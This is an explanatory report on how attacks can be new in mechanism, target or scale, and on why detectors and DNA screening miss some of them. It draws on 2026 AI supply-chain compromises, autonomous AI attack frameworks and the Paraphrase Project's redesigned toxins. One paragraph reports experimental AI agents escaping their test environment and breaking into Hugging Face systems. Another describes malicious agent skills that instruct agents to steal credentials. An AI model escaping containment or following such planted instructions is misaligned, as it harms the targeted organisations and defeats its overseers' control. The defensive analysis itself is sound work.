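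Cheaper attacks may also let criminals who used to go after small victims reach larger, better-defended ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls this shift "target uplift". A large bank already considers itself a target, so the shift would bring it new attackers without making it a new target.

A profit threshold protects an asset only from attackers who want a profit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers attacks on the shared systems that many financial firms' AI agents rely on. It argues that cost can steer profit-seekers towards easier victims, but that a state preparing for disruption is nearly indifferent to cost. If so, the record of past attacks, which are mostly criminal, would be little guide to the danger to those shared systems. An owner who leaves an asset off the list because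 attacking it wouldn't be profitable should therefore write down which attackers they had in mind and what they assumed an attack would cost, so they can reconsider when either changes.

### Targets that did not exist

A list can also go out of date when its owner acquires something new. Many companies have recently added AI software, and in 2026 attackers repeatedly used old methods against it.

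LiteLLM is a library that lets a program switch between language models from different companies. On March 24 a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where programmers download software. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they choose to install. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the group had used the same methods against security tools a few days earlier. It also quotes researchers at the security company Sonatype, who explain that LiteLLM often has access to the keys for several AI services because it sits between those services and a company's programs. If a company had listed its valuable secrets before it used AI, the list wouldn't include those keys.

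The keys are valuable in themselves. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* describes "token jacking", in which thieves resell access to a victim's AI account at a discount while the victim gets the bill. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found companies that had lost millions of dollars before they noticed. One of its directors called this a new spin on the theft of computing resources. If a company's list already includes "accounts where a thief can run up a bill", and its plan sets a spending limit on all of them, the AI account isn't a new target. But the director added that companies often give developers high limits to encourage experimentation.

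Skills for AI agents are more plausibly a new target. A skill is a set of instructions that teaches an agent a task, and people share skills through public registries. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied skills on one registry under similar names, waited until people had installed them, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family reached 1.7 million installs, counting repeat installs by the same user. Lookalike names and malicious updates are familiar from ordinary software, but skills would be a new target for a company whose plan covers only programs and not a page of instructions. Because the agent follows the instructions, skills also raise the same question about mechanism as prompt injection, which the profile should record separately.

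### New victims of a familiar type

The usual error is to record a new victim as a new target. On March 27, three days after the attack on LiteLLM, somebody published a poisoned version of a library for Telnyx, a telephone service. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* attributes it to the same campaign, which had started with the security scanner Trivy on March 19 and continued with tools from the security company Checkmarx. An analyst who counted each name as a separate target could record four new targets in nine days. But if a company's list of targets includes "packages that our developers install", it already covers Telnyx's library, even if nobody at the company has heard of Telnyx. Trivy is less clear, because a company might have listed its scanner only as a defence.

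A victim that makes something fashionable is not necessarily a new target. On November 17 somebody published two poisoned versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends installing only approved versions from an internal copy, deleting build environments after each job, letting credentials expire within an hour, and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. None of these measures is specific to AI. The toolkit was not a new kind of target, because a company that already took these measures for every package would have applied them to the toolkit without considering AI agents.

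An attack on a familiar victim can also have a new target. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers poisoned LiteLLM again in October. By then, researchers had linked data from the March theft to 2,488 corporate domains. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in by taking access tokens from the logs of the company's own LiteLLM system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes includes a user's token in a response, so a log of responses can contain credentials. Any company that had updated its list since March would have included the LiteLLM library, but it could easily have left out the logs.

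## Testing for a new scale

A security firm with six vans can answer six break-ins at once. If seven happen at the same time, one goes unanswered, however well the firm understands copied badges. Testing for a new scale means comparing the size of the attack with the defender's capacity, which here is six break-ins at once.

1. Name the figure that the owner sized the defence for, with its unit and where it comes from.
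2. Measure the attack in the same unit and check that it exceeds the figure.
3. Check that the planned response would have worked against a smaller or slower version of the attack. If a van couldn't have stopped even one of the break-ins, the failure has another cause.
4. Check that the method and targets are on the owner's list. If they aren't, substitute ones that are and check that the same volume and speed would still have defeated the defence.

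| What the attack may exceed | Figure to name | Example from the office building |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Cases the defence can handle in a given time | Reception can replace 40 badges a day |
| Speed | Time the defence takes to act | A van arrives 20 minutes after an alarm |
| Simultaneity | Cases it can handle at the same moment | The firm has six vans |
| Duration | Time for which it can keep up the effort | The guards can work double shifts for a week |

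An increase in attacks is a new scale only if it exceeds what a defender can handle. Google's threat analysts counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). If all 22 affected its software, a company that can install 30 urgent updates a month could still keep up, but the same month would be a new scale for a company that can install only ten.

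Owners often don't record their team's capacity, but an analyst can usually work it out from staffing or from contracts with outside firms. The busiest day on record is a poor substitute because the team may have been able to handle more that day.

### When quantity changes the outcome

Below the threshold, each additional attack adds work but doesn't change the result, because someone still deals with it in time. The outcome changes in kind when some attacks start to get a different result, such as a late response or none at all. A simple model from queueing theory shows how abruptly this can happen.

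Suppose a security team can close 20 incidents a day when it has enough work to stay busy. If *a* incidents arrive on an average day, and *a* is below 20, the average time between an incident's arrival and its closure is

1/(20 − *a*) days.

Multiplying this by *a* gives the average number of open incidents.

| Arrivals per day | Average time to closure | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 days | 1 |
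| 18 | 0.5 days | 9 |
| 19.5 | 2 days | 39 |
| 19.9 | 10 days | 199 |
| Above 20 | No stable average | Keeps growing |

When arrivals rise from 18 to 19.5 a day, an increase of only about 8%, incidents stay open four times as long. At 25 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about five incidents every day.

The model assumes that incidents arrive at random, independently and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that the team works on one incident at a time, that most incidents take little time and a few take much longer (handling times follow an exponential distribution), and that every incident stays in the queue until the team closes it. The averages are long-run ones, and waits for a team this close to its limit could take many months to settle at them. Real attacks often come in bursts, which makes the waits longer. Real teams also deal with serious incidents first, which shortens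 the wait for those and lengthens it for the rest. If incidents arrived at perfectly even intervals and each took exactly a twentieth of a day, none would have to wait, even at 19.5 a day. But if arrivals stay above the 20 a day that the team can close, the backlog grows whatever their pattern.

The same arithmetic shows why duration matters. Suppose the team normally gets 18 incidents a day, and an attack raises this to 30 for five days. The backlog grows by ten a day, to about 50. Once the attack stops, the team can reduce the backlog by only two a day, so catching up takes another 25 days. An attacker who repeated this every month would keep the team permanently behind.

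Extra staff can help with a queue but not with an attack that finishes before anyone responds. In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents there to steal other people's credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the criminal planned, built and carried out the campaign in under six hours and obtained thousands of credentials. If a company reviews its alerts at nine each morning, a campaign like this could start at six in the evening and be over by midnight, so doubling the number of analysts at the morning review would make no difference. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, predicts that criminals will gravitate to attacks "faster than we can respond to".

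### Simultaneous failure

Owners can manage with little spare capacity if they have backup elsewhere. The firm with six vans may have an agreement to borrow more from a neighbouring firm on busy nights, and a company may keep copies of its records at several sites. These arrangements work as long as the neighbour has vans to spare and at least one copy is safe. An attack that hits both firms, or every site, at once removes the backup when the owner needs it.

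For example, suppose a company keeps its records at four sites, and each site has a 1% chance of being out of action on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four are out is

0.01⁴ = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. Now add a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of an attack that reaches every site. The chance of losing all four rises to about one in a thousand, which is 100,000 times higher, and a fifth site that the same attack could reach would barely reduce it. The figure to name is therefore how many sites the plan can lose together. To find out whether one attack could exceed it, an analyst should look for things the sites share, such as software, an administrator's password or a repair contractor.

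An attack that repeats one step at many sites belongs under scale, unless the attacker also had to join known methods in an unplanned way to reach all the sites. It resembles a new combination because the owner tolerates the loss of each site on the assumption that the others survive, but a combination joins different steps.

### The Morris worm and NotPetya

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the early internet. A common estimate, which began as little more than a guess, is that it infected about 6,000 of 60,000 machines. It destroyed no files. Morris had programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to install another anyway one time in seven, in case administrators had set machines to falsely report one. Copies piled up until machines became too slow to use.

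The worm got in through weaknesses in two common programs, easily guessed passwords, and machines that trusted each other's users. One of the program flaws was an overflow, a type of mistake that an American military study had described in 1972. Researchers at Xerox had published an account of self-copying programs in 1982, including one that got out of hand and crashed machines across their building. The mechanisms were therefore already in the specialist literature, although they were probably new to many of the administrators who had to deal with them. The ways in were not a new combination either, because they were mostly alternatives, and any one of them could have spread the worm to some machines by itself.

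The figure that the worm exceeded is harder to name, because nobody had sized a defence for the whole network. Administrators dealt with break-ins at their own sites and asked each other for help by email, so the implied figure was a few sites at a time. The worm overloaded the network that carried this email. A friend of Morris sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction found that the message got through too late because the route was clogged. Within weeks, the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses between sites. On this reconstruction, the worm was new to specialists only in its scale, while its mechanism was also new to many administrators.

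NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to the Russian military, was a less pure case of new scale. On 27 June 2017 it spread from a compromised update to a Ukrainian accounting program and made computers around the world unusable. It moved between machines partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, and partly with passwords it collected from machines it had already infected. A fully patched computer could therefore be infected because of an unpatched one on the same network. Some owners had left a few machines unpatched because they assumed that only those machines would be damaged. For them, NotPetya was also a new combination, even though both methods were known.

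NotPetya's effect on the shipping company Maersk shows that the attack's scale was new, independent of its method. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that control who may use what on a company's network. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that these servers copied their data to one another, so that any of them could restore the rest. This plan depended on at least one server continuing to run. NotPetya wiped every one that was online, and Maersk recovered the data only because a power cut had disconnected one in Ghana. Any method that reached every controller at once would have defeated the plan.

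### Multi-agent attack frameworks

Google reported in November 2026 that intruders have begun to use frameworks that divide an attack among several AI agents, which might scan a network, try known weaknesses or look for valuable data. Several of these frameworks, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, are freely available tools for testing an organisation's security. Google writes that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", meaning that attackers still use stolen passwords and unpatched systems. It considers their speed and scale a new challenge. In a warning quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once.

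In September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By November it had found one on an exposed server. The system analyzed newly released patches for popular web programs, identified the flaws they fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on those flaws without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims, but this doesn't show how many of the break-ins happened without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated attacks of this kind within three to six months, which suggests that Google doesn't consider the current ones sophisticated.

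Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in November CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. An organisation that allowed itself three days to install each patch would be exposed for most of that time to an attack that arrived within hours.

High speed can also make attacks easier to detect. Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and its security team has written detection rules based partly on the volume of activity. Google expects stealth to improve, so defenders may lose this advantage.

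An attack's scale is new only relative to what the defence was designed to handle, so the number of agents isn't enough to establish it. *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Khaama Press, 2026) describes how experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI development platform. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. That would be a new scale only for a defence designed for fewer or slower attackers.

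### The patching backlog

People who are trying to help can also overload a defence. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview's discoveries in April 2026, maintainers (the people who look after a program's code) had fully patched fewer than 1% of all the potential flaws the model had found, including those they had not yet heard about. Carlini and colleagues attribute the low percentage to the length of their own process, in which people check the most serious findings before reporting them.

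Later figures for open-source software separate the two stages. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the number of potential flaws found, and a message archived by Openwall (2026) gave how many Anthropic had reported and how many of the reported flaws maintainers had patched. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives all three numbers for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
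|---|---|---|
| Potential flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three a day. The number of reported but unpatched findings rose from 1,499 to 4,458. In May Anthropic gave some benign reasons for the low number of patches, including that it had probably missed some and that most of the usual 90 days before publication still remained. Those 90 days have since passed for the earlier reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by that date would still have been open more than five months later. Anthropic also acknowledged a real shortage of capacity, and said that some maintainers had asked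 it to report flaws more slowly.

These figures cover 680 projects, some of which may have no backlog, while the model has a single queue. Also, not every report describes a separate, real flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public record. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. So fewer than 4,458 real flaws may be waiting, but somebody still has to read the mistaken reports.

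The capacity to fix flaws can also grow. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in its November release, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday. Most flaws never become urgent. Of roughly 95,000 that received CVE numbers in 2026, only about 200 were on CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited. A team that can identify the dangerous ones has far fewer to fix urgently, but it has less time to choose them if a system can turn patches into attacks within hours.

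The backlog matters because it uses capacity that defenders would need during an attack. A team that can close 20 incidents a day and already gets 19 has room for only one more. The backlog isn't itself an attack, so it has no novelty profile.

### The dispute over whether scale is novelty

The main reason to exclude scale is that the attacker hasn't invented anything and the defender already knows the right response. Hultquist, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, says that attackers are mostly pursuing "known, unfixed issues" faster and at greater scale. A manager who blames a shortage of vans on poor foresight may pay for new ideas when they need more vans. In the queue example, a team with 19.5 arrivals a day could cut the average time to closure from two days to less than half a day by raising its daily capacity from 20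 to 22.

However, every plan also contains assumptions about quantity, and an attack can prove these wrong just as it can reveal an unknown property of a badge reader. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that defenders can no longer assume, as they long have, that they will have time to patch a flaw after it becomes known. They treat speed, scale, scope and sophistication as separate dimensions, and think an AI agent needs to excel in only one of them to be useful to an attacker. A defender who relied on having time may have to change the plan itself. Adding more of the same equipment would not have helped Maersk, for example, because NotPetya would have wiped another 150 controllers of the same kind too.

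Scale belongs in the profile because it can defeat a defence even when every other entry on the owner's list is correct. The analyst should also record whether more of the planned response would have been enough. More vans would be enough for a thousand break-ins, but more analysts in the morning would not stop a six-hour campaign that starts in the evening. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* concludes that people working at human speed cannot defend against attacks at machine speed, and recommends an AI product that Google sells. If the conclusion is right, it is a reason to automate the response, but a program doesn't need general intelligence to install patches overnight.

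## Judging which kinds narrow tools miss

A narrow defensive tool responds only to the data it receives, so it can raise an alarm at an attack that is new to everybody and miss a decades-old attack whose data looks harmless. An analyst judging whether a tool would miss an attack should therefore look at the novelty profile last.

1. Write down what the tool measures and which readings make it raise an alarm.
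2. Go through the attack and work out what reading each step would give. If none of them reaches the alarm level, the tool misses the attack.
3. Consult the novelty profile, to find out why the tool caught or missed the attack and whether it would do the same with others of that kind.

The tool turns its data x into a score f(x) and raises an alarm when f(x) exceeds a threshold t. In catalogue matching, f(x) measures similarity to the nearest catalogue entry. In anomaly detection, it measures distance from a learned model of normal behaviour. The novelty profile compares the attack's record (M, J, T, V) with the owner's list. Detection instead depends on x, the trace the attack leaves in the tool's data, which can be the same for two attacks with very different records.

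Suppose the office building's only tool is a program that reads the door log. It raises an alarm when one badge appears in two places at once, or when a door opens without a badge and no fire alarm is sounding.

| Attack | What the log records | Alarm? | Novelty profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied badge, used while its owner is on holiday | One ordinary entry | No | Nothing new |
| Reader fault after a power cut | A door opening without a badge | Yes | New mechanism |
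| Re-entry after a false fire alarm | An alarm, an all-clear and a returning crowd | No | New combination |
| Copied badge at the ventilation panel | Nothing, because the panel has no connection to the log | No | New target |
| Copied badges at a thousand buildings | Many badges in two places at once | Yes, but there are only six vans | New scale |

The program misses the copied badge, which has been on the manager's list from the start, but catches the reader fault, which nobody knew about.

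Killourhy, Maxion and Tan (2004), in *A defense-centric taxonomy based on attack manifestations*, tested a similar idea on real detection software. They sorted 25 attacks by the anomalies each produces in the data that a sensor collects. Most taxonomies instead sort attacks by the attacker's goal, such as turning an ordinary user's account into an administrator's. When checked against an intrusion-detection system, the anomaly-based taxonomy was better than a well-known goal-based one at predicting which attacks a detector could catch. A defender who knows that a detector handles one kind of anomaly can then expect it to handle every attack that produces the same kind.

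Twenty-five attacks is a small sample, and the categories depend on the sensor, so a defender who installs a different one has to sort the attacks again. But the result is still a reason to be cautious about the novelty profile. In a later paper on classifying threats, Applegate and Stavrou say the vast majority of taxonomies centre on the attacker. The four kinds of novelty are only partly an exception, because they depend on the defender's plans but don't depend on the sensors. There is no particular reason to expect these kinds to predict detection well.

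### Snort and attacks newer than its rules

The program Snort compares network traffic with a set of rules, each describing something that an attack's traffic would contain. People often say that such programs cannot detect zero-day attacks. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, pointed out that nobody had checked this, and tested Snort on 356 severe attacks. Holm deliberately used an old official rule set, so 183 of the attacks were zero-days relative to it. The rules should in theory have covered the other 173.

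Snort detected 17% of the unknown attacks on average and 54% of the known ones. Holm then looked at how the rules had caught the unknown attacks, how prone those rules were to false alarms, and how easily an attacker could evade them. This check lowered the detection rate for unknown attacks to a conservative estimate of 8.2%.

So the common claim is wrong, although 8.2% is not much protection. If every attack counts equally, Snort missed about 152 unknown attacks and about 80 known ones, so roughly a third of the attacks it missed were already known. If somebody had written rules for all the unknown attacks, and those rules had worked no better than the existing ones, Snort would still have missed 46% of the total.

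Old rules sometimes catch new flaws, partly because a rule can describe the traffic needed to exploit a type of mistake, and several flaws may need similar traffic. Esler (2013), who worked for the company that developed Snort, wrote on the Snort mailing list that the company's rule-writers quite often came across a vulnerability that an existing rule already covered. They called this "prior coverage" and added a reference to the old rule. He gives no rate, but the explanation fits the record of zero-days, many of which are close variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

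Holm's percentages are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one program with an outdated set of rules, and far more network traffic is now encrypted, so a program like Snort can inspect less of it. The attacks exploited new individual flaws, but most of those flaws were probably old types of mistake, so the percentages don't show how well Snort would detect a new mechanism. Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives*, have since proposed a method for tracing Snort's misses to their causes. Knowing the causes is more useful to a defender than knowing an overall rate, because a missing rule and a rule that doesn't work need different fixes.

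### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

The best-documented case of a tool missing something old comes from biology. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification. A gene specifies a chain of amino acids, which folds into a protein, and the protein's shape largely determines what it does. Before a company makes a gene, its screening software compares the order with a database of sequences from known toxins and pathogens, and flags the order for review if it resembles an entry closely enough.

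The software compares sequences, while a toxin's effect depends mostly on its shape. In nature, proteins that are similar in one are usually similar in the other. But many different sequences can fold into nearly the same shape, so a protein that the software doesn't match to a known toxin may still act like one.

The industry had already dealt with a milder version of this problem. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, and biologists began to routinely rewrite genes so that other organisms would produce the protein more efficiently. In a podcast from Microsoft Research (2025), Tessa Alexanian of the biosecurity organisation IBBIS recalls that every company then had to compare protein sequences as well as DNA, which many already did.

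In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI design software to produce thousands of variants of ricin, a plant toxin. They changed the toxin's sequence while trying to preserve its shape. They called the work the Paraphrase Project because it resembled rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that they sent the sequences to four DNA companies and that nearly all the sequences passed screening.

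A White House biosecurity official described this as the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says the analogy isn't perfect, because the researchers were looking for a weakness before anyone exploited it.

Ricin might have been a special case, so the team repeated the exercise with 72 proteins, 62 of them controlled toxins and 10 from viruses. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the results. The team generated about 76,000 designs, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (2025). It used computer predictions to pick those most likely to keep the original's function, and focused on whether the tools flagged them.

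The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins, but their results on the redesigned versions varied. *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story in *Science* published with the paper, reports that one tool missed more than 75% of them, and Wittmann says in the podcast that in some cases the unpatched tools flagged "barely anything". *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the developers patched the tools, they detected an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work.

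The improvement after the patch was clearly large, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give its size. The 75% is for the worst tool, while the 97% is an average over all the tools and covers only the more plausible designs.

The developers improved the tools quickly. Wittmann says the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two of the discovery, presumably the one about ricin. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* puts the whole effort to develop and distribute a patch at ten months. The patched tools are still narrow tools that compare sequences, though Alexanian describes them as more flexible because they look for anything within the range of natural proteins.

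Nobody made any of the proteins for the *Science* paper, so it doesn't show that any redesigned toxin would have worked. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, told the Science Media Centre that getting from a sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that current design software may not be good enough to produce proteins that keep their function and look different enough to escape the patched tools.

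### How far the patch goes

The team also tested whether the patched tools can recognise redesigned genes from short pieces, since a customer might order these instead of the whole gene. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, 2026) started with pieces of 200 nucleotides (DNA letters), the length that a 2024 US government framework says tools should be able to screen. The framework recommends reducing this to 50 by October 2026. Two of the four tools worked reliably down to about 50 without changes. Of the other two, one missed too many pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

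The study scores each tool by Matthews correlation coefficient, a single number that takes account of both kinds of error. If TP and TN are the numbers of harmful and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly, and FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and misses, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8.

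Two features of the study limit what these scores mean in practice. First, it used only designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged as whole genes, so it shows whether a tool that recognises a design can also recognise a piece of it, but not how the tools handle pieces of designs they had missed. Second, the test set contained 5,505 sequences of concern and only 1,036 harmless ones, whereas nearly all real orders are harmless. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience puts the number of people who have tried to produce malicious proteins at "close to zero", so even if a tool has a good score, nearly all its alarms on real orders could be false.

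A patch also doesn't change what the tools measure. Wittmann and colleagues found that detection fell as the pieces became less like the natural protein, and they expect existing tools to fail if design software becomes able to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. They think current software largely can't do this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) predicts that screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years while protein design gradually undermines it.

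The Paraphrase Project and the Snort test are good evidence for the order of the procedure. Ricin has been on lists of dangerous toxins for decades, and a redesigned version that works would harm the body in the same way, so an analyst who asked only whether the toxin's mechanism was known would have expected the software to catch it. Whether the method of evasion was new depends on how the screening company had described the methods it planned for. A company that had planned only for respelled DNA could reasonably record redesigned proteins as a new mechanism for getting past its software, while one whose entry read "anything that changes the sequence and keeps the function" could not. The software would have missed the designs under either description. Snort, conversely, caught some attacks that were new to its rules, because their traffic resembled traffic the rules already covered.

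### Anomaly detection and rare attacks

An anomaly detector does not need a database of known attacks, so it is the obvious tool to try against new ones. In 2010 the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why organisations so rarely used anomaly detection against network intruders, despite many years of research and the success of machine learning in other fields.

Their central objection is that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its examples, and a new attack by definition doesn't. A spam filter learns from large amounts of both spam and ordinary mail. A detector trained only on ordinary traffic has to assume that its examples cover everything legitimate and that anything else is hostile. But legitimate traffic changes constantly as people install programs, move files and change their habits.

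Sommer and Paxson also point out that mistakes have unusually serious consequences in this field. If an online shop recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it, but an analyst may spend a long time investigating a false alarm. An alarm shows only that something is unusual, while the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack. In the office building, a program can detect that the cleaner's badge opened the side door at three in the morning, but somebody still has to find out whether a thief has the badge or the cleaner has changed shifts.

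They advised researchers to decide which threat they want to find, keep an anomaly detector's scope narrow, and examine what its alarms mean. This is close to the opposite of asking one detector to find every attack nobody has thought of, but they did not conclude that people should give up on anomaly detection.

Arithmetic makes the problem worse. Suppose a company's network produces 10 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector catches 90% of the hostile events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it gives

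10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts, and

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, the company needs about 104 analysts working eight-hour days just to read them. More generally, if p is the share of events that are hostile, d the detection rate and q the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

dp / (dp + q(1 − p)).

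Because p is one in a million here, the result depends almost entirely on q, the false-alarm rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add one true alert a day and leave the 10,000 false ones. The next table keeps detection at 90% and varies q.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 8% |
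| 0.0001% | 10 | 47% |

A second detector can help considerably. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the company can investigate only the events that both flag, which leaves about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones. But independence is hard to achieve, because the same innocent event may trigger both detectors. For example, a cleaner covering a colleague's shift in another building would be at an unusual door at an unusual hour.

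Tools that don't rely on anomaly detection have this problem too. Sommestad and Franke reported in 2015 that more than 98% of the alerts Snort produced during a cyber security exercise were false. Banks can use anomaly detection for card fraud partly because alerts are easy to check, and a text message to the customer is often enough. A defender should therefore consider how much work it takes to check an alert as well as how often the detector is right.

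To estimate how well a detector will handle unfamiliar attacks, researchers often leave one family of attacks out of its training data and then test it on that family. Sarhan and colleagues reported in 2023 that systems tested this way caught most of the families they had not been trained on, but did badly on some, namely those whose traffic differed most from the attacks used in training. This is roughly what one would expect from Sommer and Paxson's objection. Because the systems in the 2023 study had learned from examples of attacks, what they did was closer to matching traffic loosely against known attacks than to detecting departures from normal behaviour.

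These tests are easy to misread. The omitted family is new to the detector, but its mechanism may be the same as that of a family left in. Attacks all generated in one laboratory may share incidental similarities that the detector picks up. The detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate at a realistic share of hostile events, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every omitted family.

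The kinds of novelty an anomaly detector misses depend on what it records. Novel scale is probably the easiest to detect because a surge of activity stands out, although detecting it doesn't add capacity to respond. A new target that sends the detector no data produces no anomaly. When the mechanism is new, the attacker's later behaviour may be easier to detect than the break-in. The detector may catch an intruder who enters through an unknown flaw and then copies the whole customer database, but it may miss one who reads a few files that the account's owner reads every day.

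### Protections that don't need to recognise the attack

Category-independent constraints have no alarm, so the first two steps of the procedure are different for them. The analyst writes down what the constraint prevents, then asks whether the attack needs it. If so, the attack fails even if it is unfamiliar. The weakness of a constraint is usually an assumption about what attackers need or about whether the constraint blocks every way of getting it.

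Memory-safe languages guarantee that a program cannot corrupt memory, for example through a use-after-free error. The guarantee covers undiscovered flaws and known ones equally well. But it relies on the compiler and on any sections of code where programmers have switched the checks off. It also doesn't cover other types of mistake, and memory-safe code could have prevented only about a third of the zero-days that Google tracked in 2025.

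Isolation keeps a compromised program away from the rest of a system, but only if the designers have closed every route between the two. Spectre showed how this can fail, because two programs that could not read each other's memory still shared a cache. Similarly, the fire doors in the office building isolate the offices well until a fire alarm unlocks them. Designers often need such exceptions, and an attacker who can trigger one does not have to defeat the barrier.

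ExploitGym provides some evidence of how much these protections help against AI systems. Claude Mythos Preview lost about 70% of its successful exploits when Wang and colleagues switched on the standard defences. Part of the drop may be chance, because they repeated only the tasks the model had already solved, and it might have failed some of those on a second try anyway. Even so, the defences stopped many exploits without identifying them, but some still worked, so layers of protection are not a guarantee.

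Rate limits cap how often something can happen. They are the most direct response to novel scale, but each limit applies to some unit, such as a badge, an account or a network address. If the limit is L actions an hour and the attacker controls n units, the attacker can perform up to

L × n

actions an hour. A limit of ten password guesses an hour protects one account well. Somebody who tries a common password once on each of 100,000 accounts never reaches it. A flood of traffic from many machines exploits the same weakness, and Mirkovic and Reiher, who classified such attacks and the defences against them, chose their categories to bring out the features that dictate countermeasures. Rate limits are also useless if one action does all the damage, and a strict limit can lock out legitimate users during an attack.

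*Function-based screening* is the proposed successor to comparing DNA sequences. It predicts what a protein would do and flags a DNA order if the protein could perform a harmful function. It isn't strictly category-independent, because somebody has to list the harmful functions. But it doesn't need to recognise a particular toxin, so it would be unaffected by the kind of sequence changes that the Paraphrase Project tried.

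*Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might be possible. Of the vast number of conceivable proteins, very few do anything useful, because a working protein has to fold properly and fit the molecule it acts on. Fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may have even a simple function, such as binding to a molecule. An attacker who changes a protein's sequence still has to meet these physical requirements, and a model can learn to recognise what the sequences that meet them have in common.

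They propose starting with small specialist models, each of which screens for one harmful function. A model can confidently rule the function out, flag it as likely, or return an uncertain result, and a person reviews the order in the last two cases. Protein toxins would come first because biologists understand them relatively well, followed by the proteins that viruses use to enter cells. More complicated functions, such as interfering with the immune system, would be added once better data is available.

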